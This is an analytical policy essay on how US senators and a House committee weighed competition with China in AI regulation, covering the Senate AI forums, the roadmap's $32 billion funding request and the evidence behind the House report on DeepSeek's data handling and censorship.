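William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, supported the framework's oversight body and transparency rules. He also testified that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony gave a more concrete basis to Matheny's 2023 worry about theft and his case for licences that require good security.

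Blumenthal and Hawley have since turned some of these ideas into bills, but none has become law. Their 2023 bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. This is close to licensing, although developers would have to cooperate with the tests rather than obtain a permit. According to Solender, the two senators were still pressing for a vote on an AI bill in autumn 2026.

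### How much did China matter?

The 2023 hearings produced many objections to licensing or to a new agency, some of them from people who wanted both.

| Objection | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| China or another country could overtake a slower American industry | Altman |
| Developers could move abroad | Dally |
| Start-ups and researchers could not bear the burden | Altman, Marcus, Smith, Dally |
| Industry could capture the agency | Marcus, Hawley, Blumenthal |
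| The agency could lack money and expertise | Blumenthal |
| A new agency could delay action on present harms | Montgomery |
| Congress would struggle to define what needs a licence | Hirono, Ossoff |

Competition with China was a minor objection by this measure, well behind regulatory capture and harm to start-ups. The categories overlap, since Dally opposed heavy burdens on academics and entrepreneurs partly because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. Marcus feared that an agency would keep out small companies while doing nothing about the large ones, a concern that didn't depend on competition with China.

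Distrust of agencies also left room for compromise. Hawley preferred lawsuits to a regulator in May, but by September he backed a framework that included both. Blumenthal had argued in July that letting people sue was a good check on an agency that industry had captured. The worry about China is harder to resolve through the design of a licensing system, because any effective system will sometimes delay a leading developer.

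However, these hearings are a poor guide to the views of Congress as a whole. Blumenthal said he was using them to build a coalition for legislation, and most of his witnesses already accepted some regulation. Members who thought any new rule would help China had little reason to come and say so. They also never had to vote on the framework, so it is unknown how many would have opposed it for that reason.

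## What did the Senate's AI forums and roadmap take from competition with China?

In his June 2023 speech at CSIS, Schumer treated China as a reason to write American AI rules, though he named the CCP only once in the text that Senate Democrats published. Over the next eleven months, he and the other three senators in his working group relied more on the argument that China was investing heavily in AI, so the United States should spend more to stay ahead.

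### The SAFE Innovation speech

Schumer called his plan SAFE Innovation, for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, and described innovation as its "north star". He used "foundations" to mean democratic values and trustworthy elections. According to a summary by the government technology news site MeriTalk, one aim under that heading was to "stop China from writing the rules of the road on AI".

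Schumer was confident that most of the world would adopt a good American system of rules. He thought most countries wanted a single system, and that they would choose the American one because the United States had the largest economy and led in innovation. When Gregory Allen of CSIS asked him about proposals already under way in the European Union, Britain, Singapore, China and Brazil, Schumer replied that none of them had "captured the imagination of the world", according to CSIS.

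Allen also asked how the plan compared with regulation in closed societies such as China. Schumer said that President Xi and a few others could call for a lot of facial recognition and "it's done", while he would have to include everybody and build a consensus. He expected building a consensus to make the work harder but the result more successful. He said legislation would take months, not years.

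If Schumer was right that whoever sets the norms first will shape everyone else's, Congress had a good reason to hurry. It was competing with the European Union as well as China to write the rules. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* noted that the EU was about to finalise its AI Act when the last forum ended in December. Rounds, one of Schumer's partners, said then that he was not concerned about falling behind in regulating AI, even though the project had begun with that worry.

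### How the forums worked

The nine forums took place on six days, and more than 150 experts attended. According to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), the senators asked for written statements of up to five pages beforehand and then moderated a discussion. They invited every other senator but kept out the press and the public. Schumer's office published most of the statements along with his opening and closing remarks.

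There is no public transcript, so the evidence of what people said comes from those documents and from guests who later spoke to reporters. Many of them spoke to Miller (2023), whose *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* is the fullest account of the series. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who went to the first forum, called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing legislation. Guests could speak more freely than at a hearing, but the format makes it hard to check several claims the senators later made about what the guests agreed on.

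### The first forum: safeguards and falling behind

The first forum brought 22 guests to the Capitol, including Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, as well as union and civil rights leaders. More than 65 senators came, though they could not ask questions. When Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand, but they disagreed about whether to create a new agency or rely on existing ones.

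In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer distinguished two kinds of innovation. "Sustainable" innovation meant tools and laws that make AI safer, and he said the government must require safeguards because some companies and foreign adversaries would never adopt them voluntarily. "Transformative" innovation meant new cures, better education and stronger national security. He brought up China only when discussing transformative innovation, saying that adversaries like China were "investing huge resources to get ahead" and that the United States could fall behind.

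In September, Schumer cited bad actors in general as the reason for safeguards, and China as a reason to invest. The two arguments are compatible, and he wanted both safeguards and investment. But he no longer presented American rules as a way to keep China from writing the rules first, which had been the more distinctive idea in his June speech. The investment argument is much easier for an AI company to support.

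### The second forum: money, start-ups and a warning about winning

The forum on innovation, on 24 October, had 21 guests. The best known was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had told an interviewer that summer that his AI policy conversations in Washington "go very differently" once someone brings up China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). A week before the forum, he published a manifesto that called any slowing of AI that causes preventable deaths "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Schumer listened to him. His remark about Washington is useful evidence of how an investor saw the race framing's effect on officials, but not of whether the framing was accurate.

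The trade group TechNet said in a statement that day that America was "in a race to win the next era of innovation" against China and others. Two of the guests, the investors John Doerr and Steve Case, sat on its executive council, but their own written statements emphasized different points.

*Written Statement by John Doerr* (Doerr, 2023) made the most quantitative case that China was catching up. Doerr wrote that American private investment in AI was three times China's in 2022. But he also wrote that the US had gone from making twice as many venture capital deals as China in 2022 to 1.3 times as many in the first half of 2023, which put China "hot on our heels". He cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add $600 billion a year to China's economy by 2030.

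These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A count of deals treats a small investment the same as a very large one, and six months is a short time in a volatile market. McKinsey forecast how much Chinese industry might gain from using AI, but a country can gain a lot from a technology without leading its development. Doerr's own figure for money invested showed a large American lead. He used the comparison to argue for federal research funding, more visas for computer scientists and an antitrust policy that would make start-ups easier to sell, which would also help venture capital firms like his. He also wanted "prudent safeguards" and did not claim that China was a reason to refuse them.

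Case, a co-founder of AOL, argued that the United States would out-innovate China by keeping big technology companies from dominating AI. In his *Written Statement by Steve Case* (2023), he recalled that the internet had flourished after a court broke up AT&T and regulators forced phone companies to open their networks. He feared that Congress, worried about dangerous AI, might restrict open-source models and leave the technology to a few large firms. He thought this would be a mistake because America's strength lay in many competing start-ups rather than top-down direction like China's. Like Doerr's, his conclusion suited an investor in start-ups, but his argument supports regulating large companies' conduct as much as it supports leaving AI alone.

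Ylli Bajraktari put China closer to the centre of his case than any other guest did. He leads the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank he founded with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In his view, Beijing had "unambiguously signaled its global ambitions" and directly challenged American dominance in AI. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, he asked for $32 billion for non-defence research, a higher cap on skilled-worker visas and a White House council on technology competition. He also wanted regulators to concentrate on the most consequential uses of AI, and thought a central authority might later fill the gaps between regulators. He wrote that governments that balanced innovation with safety would "gain a competitive advantage", which is close to what Schumer had argued in June.

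Max Tegmark, president of the institute behind the pause letter, rejected the idea that the United States would benefit from building the most powerful AI first. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, warned that even if the country "won" a race to build uncontrollable systems, it could lose its stability, security and possibly the human species. He asked for audits and licences before developers deploy highly capable models, registration of large training runs, and cybersecurity standards to keep rivals from stealing American systems.

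Tegmark also made an argument relevant to people who mainly want to stay ahead of China. He wrote that after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the United States authorised no new reactors for more than 30 years. An AI disaster could similarly set the industry back far more than an audit would. The comparison is imperfect, because American utilities had already been cancelling reactors before the accident. Still, people who oppose a rule because it might delay AI development by months should also consider the delay that a serious accident could cause. None of the other written statements discussed here accounted for that delay.

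*Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum* does not mention China. In the remarks, Schumer said that American leadership "can't be done on the cheap" and that almost all of the experts had called for robust, sustained federal investment. He then gave the figure of at least $32 billion a year. The roadmap later made the stronger claim that "all of the attendees" had agreed on spending at least that much. Without a transcript, it is impossible to say which version is right.

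### The eighth forum: extreme risks

The forum on "doomsday scenarios" took place on the morning of 6 December. Its seventeen guests included Bengio and Russell, who had both testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Schumer asked each guest for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some guests gave a number, and others rejected the question. Russell told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI.

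The guests who played down the risk of catastrophe mostly worried about harm to innovation. Casado (2023), a partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that alarmist predictions could lead to "misguided regulations". Ng (2023) called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued instead that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

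Miller also lists competition with China among the topics discussed, and one guest, Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, specialises in Chinese science and technology. She and her colleague William Hannas told the senators in *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios* (2023) that they had both worked on Chinese scientific material for the CIA and now monitored threats from Chinese AI. But the guests who described the morning to Miller talked about risk, financial interests and whether to concentrate on present harms, and none of them described an argument about China.

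Schumer also did not mention China when he summed up the discussion. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that Congress must "create and enforce guardrails" to prevent a race to the bottom among unscrupulous companies. He also called for faster research on making AI safe.

### The ninth forum: national security

A few hours later, Schumer opened the forum on national security with remarks of about 450 words that mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times. He said that China was the only other country investing in AI like the United States, and that no discussion of AI for national security could ignore the competition (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*). He also said there was "no doubt" that the United States led the world in AI, but he did not say by how much, or how long that lead would last without new spending.

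Miller judged this perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums. Most of the 21 guests came from technology companies, the defence industry or the national security establishment. Two worked for civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one led a labour union. Schumer put his first questions to Schmidt. Like most of the industry guests, Schmidt called for more government funding to speed up AI development. Companies also wanted the Pentagon to become a better customer for their products. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, told Axios that AI should receive one per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

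The three guests from outside these circles raised objections that had little to do with whether China was a threat. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU said that security agencies had raced to deploy AI while "enforceable safeguards" for civil rights had barely taken shape. The ACLU warned of a two-tier system, with strong protections at most agencies and sweeping exemptions for defence and intelligence. The Brennan Center detailed the existing exemptions in federal law and in President Biden's executive order on AI. Matthew Biggs, whose union represents professional and technical workers, wanted humans involved in all national security decisions. He noted that companies asking the government to "make big bets on AI" were talking about billions of taxpayers' dollars for "something that we're not even sure about".

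Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, disputed the suggestion of recklessness. She told Miller that nobody was proposing to adopt AI "willy nilly", and that the question was how to expand its use quickly but responsibly. This answers Biggs only in part, because the Pentagon's ethical commitments were voluntary and Toomey was asking for enforceable rules.

Schumer ended the session by listing three points on which he believed there was consensus: American leadership strengthens national security, keeping that leadership requires robust investment in defence AI, and no such effort can ignore competition with China (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, 2023). He had said the first and third almost word for word in his opening remarks, before anyone else spoke.

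The roadmap also attributes parts of Schumer's opening remarks to the forum's participants. It says they "raised awareness" of countries like China that were investing heavily in commercial AI and aggressively seeking more AI capacity and resources. These phrases come, lightly edited, from Schumer's remarks, as does a passage about cyber capabilities, drones and fighter jets. Many of the guests probably agreed with him, but the roadmap's summary of this forum is poor evidence of what they thought about China, because much of it came from Schumer.

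Talking to reporters afterwards, the senators used competition with China to argue for different policies. Schumer called for more money, and Young called for trade policies and regulations that would work across Western countries, according to FedScoop's *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge*. Rounds came closest to using the competition as an argument against regulation. He expected the EU's rules to drive AI development to the United States, and did not want American rules to "chase AI development to our adversaries". Like Dally in September, he gave no example of a developer who had moved.

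### Where the roadmap mentions China

The roadmap by the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group consists mostly of requests to Senate committees. Few of those requests mention China or adversaries.

| Subject | What the senators wrote about China or adversaries | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | The CCP is racing ahead and trying to shape the technology | Continued work on federal rules for testing and deployment |
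| Social scoring | The CCP uses it widely | Consideration of a ban on using AI for it |
| Energy | The country must remain competitive with the CCP | Action on AI's rising demand for power |
| Digital trade | China and Russia promote censorship and surveillance | Trade policies that leave no vacuum for them to fill |
| Foreign AI research | Adversaries are developing AI, including AGI | Legislation to support long-term monitoring |
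| Biological weapons | Adversaries might seek what they need for AI-enhanced weapons | Consideration of two commissions' proposals |
| Very powerful AI systems | An adversary might acquire one | A way to decide when a system should be classified |

The senators use China as a reason to support a rule in two of these passages, and as a reason to reject one in none of them. They wanted a ban on social scoring partly to set the United States apart from the CCP, though they cited no evidence for how widely the CCP used AI for this. They presented a federal framework for self-driving vehicles as a way to keep up with China, because companies need legal permission to put such vehicles on the road. People who treat regulation as a delay tend to overlook that a rule can speed an industry up, as this one would.

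The senators also supported export controls, though their passages on the subject do not name China. They wanted more staff and better data systems for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls. They asked committees to study security mechanisms inside advanced chips, much as Matheny had suggested in April 2023, and to work out "when, or if" the government should control the export of powerful AI systems.

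### What the senators said about mandatory rules and AGI

The roadmap does not propose licensing, a pause or a new regulator. The senators said existing consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI, and that committees should fill any gaps. Where necessary, Congress could place "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI", such as testing or transparency. They firmly supported a comprehensive federal privacy law.

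They were more tentative about the most capable models. They encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed industry standards, which left both the testing and the standards to industry. They asked committees to consider a "risk regime" based on what AI systems can do, provided that it protected proprietary information and allowed American innovation to continue. They also asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when to require evaluations of models before deployment. Amodei had asked Congress for mandatory tests of that kind ten months earlier.

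The roadmap discussed AGI in its national security chapter, just after the passage about monitoring adversaries, rather than in its chapter on AI risks. It noted that experts disagreed about what AGI is, and recommended that committees define it better, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy to match. This was a reasonable response to the disagreement at the eighth forum, but it set no deadline and would not have bound any developer.

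The roadmap's text does not show that competition with China kept stronger rules out. The senators included only what all four of them could support, and one of them, Rounds, feared driving developers abroad. Forum guests had also disagreed about regulation for reasons unrelated to China. But competition may have had a less direct effect. In an interview before the roadmap's release, the four senators said they had to find consensus while countries like China were investing heavily, according to Fortune (2024). People in a hurry to agree are likely to settle on whatever the fewest people oppose, which in these forums was research funding.

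### The $32 billion

The senators' most specific request was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible". They suggested emergency appropriations to close the gap between current spending and that level. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) notes that research received more attention than any other subject in the roadmap.

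The senators did not mention China when they asked for the $32 billion, but the figure came from a plan for staying ahead of it. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defence bill for fiscal year 2019, recommended doubling non-defence funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The roadmap gives the last three steps as $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The commission also warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade, a warning Lospinoso had cited to Rounds's subcommittee.

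Schmidt had chaired the commission and Bajraktari had been its executive director. Their new organisation, the SCSP, continued the commission's work. They were two of only five people whom the roadmap lists at more than one forum. The others were Karp, Eric Fanning (who leads the aerospace industry's trade association) and Amanda Ballantyne (from the AFL-CIO union federation). The senators therefore heard the case for the commission's figure partly from the people who had produced it. The figure could still be right, but it was three years old and predated ChatGPT, and the senators offered no new estimate of what the money would achieve.

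Press reports disagreed about the amount. Fortune, carrying an Associated Press story, reported $32 billion over the next three years, or less than $11 billion a year. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the roadmap's figure of "at least $32 billion per year". The difference is large, since the commission's last three steps alone add up to $56 billion.

Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024) reports that Rounds defended the cost by saying that it would "pay dividends to the taxpayers of this country long term" and by pointing to China's spending, though he qualified his estimate of that spending with "probably". Comparing the two governments' spending also leaves out private investment, where Doerr's figures showed a large American lead. A better argument for public money is that companies have little reason to fund some of the work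 on the roadmap's list, including shared computing for universities, research on trustworthy AI, and testing at the federal AI Safety Institute. So some of the money that senators justified by competition with China would have funded safety work.

### The critics and the senators' defence

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected the first reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum, commended the roadmap, but most other responses were critical. The Hill called the roadmap light on specific regulations. Civil society organisations, including the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that Congress already knew enough about AI's harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and the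 growing power of a few companies, to pass enforceable laws. In their view, the senators had spent a year listening to industry and then proposed to subsidise it.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer presented the roadmap as an effort to "enhance but also regulate" AI. The senators had always said that committees would write the bills. Miller and colleagues reported that Schumer had told an SCSP conference earlier that month that he would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that committees would turn the roadmap into legislation. Rounds had given a tactical reason for this approach in December, saying that committees would be less willing to work on bills if the four senators claimed them as their own.

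This is a fair answer to the complaint that the roadmap contained no draft laws, but it does not explain why the senators were so much more precise about money than about rules. Spending is also a committee's job, that of Appropriations, yet the four senators named an amount and suggested emergency legislation to reach it sooner. They could likewise have named a date for mandatory testing and left the details to the Commerce Committee. The critics were less persuasive when they treated the funding as a gift to industry, since much of it would have gone to universities, national laboratories and government testing.

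### What followed

The argument that China was outspending the United States had helped to produce a bipartisan funding target, but Congress did not pass the emergency funding in 2024 or 2025. Annual spending bills stayed far below the levels the commission had proposed for reaching $32 billion. The CREATE AI Act, which would have given academic researchers a permanent national computing resource, lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. So did the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act, two other bills that the senators had cited in their plans for research funding.

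The roadmap's proposed rules also had little success. On the day it came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved bills on AI in elections, including a ban on deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates, but none of them became law. The comprehensive privacy bill that the senators wanted did not become law either. The clearest success was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them. The roadmap had supported considering such a law, but did not mention China when discussing it.

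The executive branch acted on exports of powerful AI systems before Congress did. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first rule to control exports of the trained parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The senators had asked committees to consider a risk regime, but in autumn 2026 Roll Call still described Congress as far from adopting guardrails.

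## Does DeepSeek spy on Americans and censor for Beijing, as the House report says?

In January 2025 a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in the United States, which gave members of Congress a specific Chinese product to worry about. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that first funded it. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 competed directly with OpenAI's o1, according to Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*.

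DeepSeek's app and website send whatever people type to the company's servers. But R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, called weights, and run it on their own hardware. People who do this keep their data to themselves, though they may still get censored answers.

The Select Committee's report on DeepSeek is its most detailed evidence for one premise of the race argument, that Chinese success in AI would harm Americans.

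### The report and the two press releases

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and concluded that it sends Americans' data to China, manipulates its answers to fit CCP propaganda, very probably copied American models, and appears to run on American chips, many of them restricted. The last two findings concern how DeepSeek built its models, so they matter less to the people who use them.

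Of the report's 43 notes, those for the findings on data and censorship cite news articles, security companies' blog posts, Chinese laws, US government lists and DeepSeek's own privacy policy. The committee cited no intelligence for either finding and no technical analysis of its own. It mentioned side-by-side tests against ChatGPT and Claude but didn't say how many questions they covered. The report's unpublished sources, which are Chinese corporate filings and a letter from OpenAI, support other parts of the report. Because the data and censorship findings rely on published sources, they are fairly easy to check.

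Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi released the report together, but each party issued its own press release. In the Republican one, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), Moolenaar called the app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal". Neither the report nor the Democratic release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), calls it that.

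| Subject | Report | Republican release | Democratic release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' data | Goes to China, by DeepSeek's own admission | Goes covertly to the CCP | Goes covertly to the CCP |
| Censorship | Reportedly 85% of cases on sensitive topics | More than 85% of responses | No figure |
| Training on American models' output | Highly likely | Certain | Likely |
| Xi Jinping Thought | Guides a government scheme in Hangzhou | Guides DeepSeek's owner | Guides DeepSeek's owner |

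The Democrats were more careful about censorship and copying, but both parties' press releases exaggerated the company's ideology. They attributed Xi Jinping Thought, the CCP's guiding ideology, to DeepSeek itself, whereas the report attributes it to the government initiative behind the state-subsidised technology corridor where DeepSeek operates. The report also lists more direct connections to the Chinese state, such as ties to a government-backed laboratory, but it says that Liang controls DeepSeek.

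### Where users' data goes

The committee is right that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China. DeepSeek (2025) said so in its privacy policy at the time of the report. The company collected what people typed, their IP addresses and device identifiers, and stored the information on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". The policy allowed it to share information with law enforcement and other public authorities when it believed in good faith that this was necessary. Its terms for European users also mentioned training its models on what people typed. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a later version of the policy, from December 2025, is even plainer about collecting and storing data in China.

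The word "covertly" in the press releases is wrong, at least about where the data goes. DeepSeek's privacy policy states where its servers are, though few people read privacy policies.

The committee also warned that DeepSeek records "even the way a person types". An early version of the policy mentioned keystroke patterns, which Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them* took to mean that DeepSeek could record every key a user presses. This is probably an overstatement, since a keystroke pattern usually means the rhythm of someone's typing, which can help to identify them. DeepSeek doesn't need to log keystrokes to read users' conversations with its chatbot.

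Once the data is in China, the government has broad legal power to demand it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" intelligence work, as *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) explains. Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security think tank, adds that companies cannot appeal against such demands to an independent court. Chinese intelligence officers could therefore probably get an American's conversations with DeepSeek if they wanted them.

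The committee gave no example of Beijing demanding user data from DeepSeek, but such a demand would be secret, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that none was made. Still, the evidence the committee presented under the heading "Spying" shows only that Beijing could spy on DeepSeek's users. That possibility may be reason enough for a Pentagon employee to avoid the app, but it is a weaker reason for someone who wants help with a recipe.

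American chatbots also collect a great deal of data. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, said that "our domestic models also ingest all of our data" without their owners explaining how they use it, according to Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. She thought the United States should fix this before taking the moral high ground. That is a good argument for an American privacy law, which the Senate roadmap had asked for the year before. It is less persuasive as a defence of DeepSeek, because the committee was concerned about which government could get the data. American officials can demand data from OpenAI too, but OpenAI can fight them in court.

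### The link to China Mobile

More specifically, the committee claims that DeepSeek sends data through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. In 2019, the Federal Communications Commission refused to let China Mobile operate in the United States.

Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity company, found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's web login page that linked the login system to China Mobile. *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reported that two academics, Serge Egelman of Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, confirmed the link at the Associated Press's request. The code appears to collect details about a user's device, which technology companies around the world do for security and advertising.

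However, Feroot and the two academics saw no data reach China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, though they could not rule out transfers for other users. Reardon thought the code probably ran for some users or some login methods. It might, for example, let China Mobile customers sign in with their phone numbers, but this is a guess, because neither company answered the AP's questions. Ivan Tsarynny, Feroot's chief executive, found it "hard to believe that something like this was accidental".

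Feroot also analysed only the website, and the code concerned logging in rather than what people say to the chatbot. The committee nevertheless put the finding under the heading "DeepSeek App Funnels Americans' Data to China".

The committee admitted that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". But in the next paragraph it wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through and sits on networks the Chinese government controls, and it soon called the website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". It had no new evidence for these stronger claims. The committee could have made a sound case from the privacy policy and Chinese law, without bringing in China Mobile.

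There is better evidence that a different Chinese company received users' data. After South Korea's privacy regulator intervened, DeepSeek suspended its service there and blocked transfers to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. According to Christakis, DeepSeek acknowledged its failures and resumed the service within ten weeks. The committee had named ByteDance among the companies whose tracking tools DeepSeek used, so its suspicion looks reasonable on this point. The episode also suggests that a determined regulator can get DeepSeek to change some practices without banning it permanently.

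### Weak encryption

The committee wrote that DeepSeek sends much of its data without meaningful protection. That claim comes from NowSecure (2025), a mobile security company that examined DeepSeek's iPhone app. The app turned off an Apple feature that stops sensitive data from leaving a phone unencrypted. It sent information about the device unencrypted, so anyone with access to the network could read or change it. Where the app did encrypt data, it used an outdated method called 3DES, and its developers had written the key into the app, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. Anyone who extracts such a key from one copy of an app can use it to decrypt data from other copies.

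These mistakes are serious, but they are poor evidence of spying for Beijing. DeepSeek receives its users' data whether or not it is encrypted in transit, so weak encryption mainly helps third parties intercept it. The committee wondered why anyone would design an app this way and contrasted it with "most platforms". Carelessness seems the most likely reason. NowSecure itself wrote that "DeepSeek is high profile, but not unique" among risky mobile apps, as Gizmodo reported.

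The committee did not mention an apparently worse lapse. In January 2025, according to Christakis, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public that contained more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys. The lapse put actual conversations at risk, but it again looks more like incompetence than espionage.

### Where the 85% came from

According to the committee, DeepSeek reportedly changes or suppresses its answers in 85% of cases when someone raises a topic the CCP considers sensitive. The source is a blog post, *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, by Ian Webster, who runs Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI models.

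Webster tested how often R1 would refuse questions that the CCP was likely to censor. He wrote some prompts himself and generated the rest with AI, for a total of 1,360. There were about 20 on each topic, including Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. When asked in one prompt how to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

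These stock replies lacked the written reasoning that R1 normally produces, so Webster counted every reply without reasoning as a refusal. By that count, R1 refused 1,156 of the 1,360 prompts, or 85%. He said the other prompts were generally "not China-specific enough" to trigger a refusal.

Webster chose every prompt because it was sensitive, so the result doesn't measure how often DeepSeek censors ordinary conversations. The report stated this limit correctly. The Republican press release instead applied the figure to all responses, claiming that "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated", and was also wrong to say "more than".

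The committee left out other limits of the figure. Webster accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rather than through DeepSeek's chatbot. He planned a comparison with an American model but did not publish one. Some of his prompts asked for help with secret or illegal activity, and an American model might also refuse those.

The refusals were also inconsistent. *The questions the Chinese government doesn't want DeepSeek AI to answer*, an Ars Technica article, describes spot checks in which DeepSeek gave detailed answers to some prompts that Webster had counted as refused. A writer for the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, tested R1 on 25 and 27 January and found that it could clearly contradict the Chinese government on several sensitive topics. These small, informal tests don't refute Webster's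 result, but they suggest that 85% is a rough estimate for one set of prompts and one way of accessing the model.

Webster's post also conflicts with the committee's account of DeepSeek's motives. The committee called the censorship "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information". Webster, whose figure it had just cited, speculated that DeepSeek had done "the bare minimum necessary to satisfy CCP controls" and had applied them crudely. He was guessing, but so was the committee, which gave no evidence for its view beyond Chinese law.

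Chinese law does require censorship. Under rules from 2023, generative AI must reflect "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert the state. These rules explain why DeepSeek would train a model to avoid certain subjects, but they cover services for the public in mainland China and do not clearly require DeepSeek to give Americans the same answers. DeepSeek may have found it cheaper to build one model for everyone, though the result for American users is much the same.

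### Filters in the app and bias in the weights

The committee correctly noted that DeepSeek censors in two ways. Software around the model can block an answer before the user sees it, and training can make the model itself avoid a subject or repeat the Chinese government's position. Downloading the weights and running the model elsewhere removes the software filter but not the effects of training.

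An early test by Fortune (2025) is only weak evidence that downloading DeepSeek's R1 avoids its censorship. In January 2025 Fortune ran a small version on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the repression of Uyghurs. It would not answer when asked whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Trump. DeepSeek had made its small versions by training other companies' open models on R1's knowledge, and those models might not have picked up all of R1's censorship.

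*R1dacted* (2025) studied censorship specific to R1 and found it in the model's weights, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. CEIAS also describes a study that found CCP slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism, where users would be less likely to expect them.

Tests of the online chatbots show heavier censorship. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders gave three Chinese chatbots more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Of the three, DeepSeek refused to answer most often. Asking in English, French or Japanese made almost no difference.

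### What US government testers found

The best evidence on DeepSeek's model weights came five months after the committee's report. On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models. CAISI compared them with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

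To measure censorship, the testers asked 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. They scored each model by the share of CCP talking points its answers repeated. They ran DeepSeek's models on their own computers, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Score in English | Score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
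| R1 | January 2025 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 5% | 12% |

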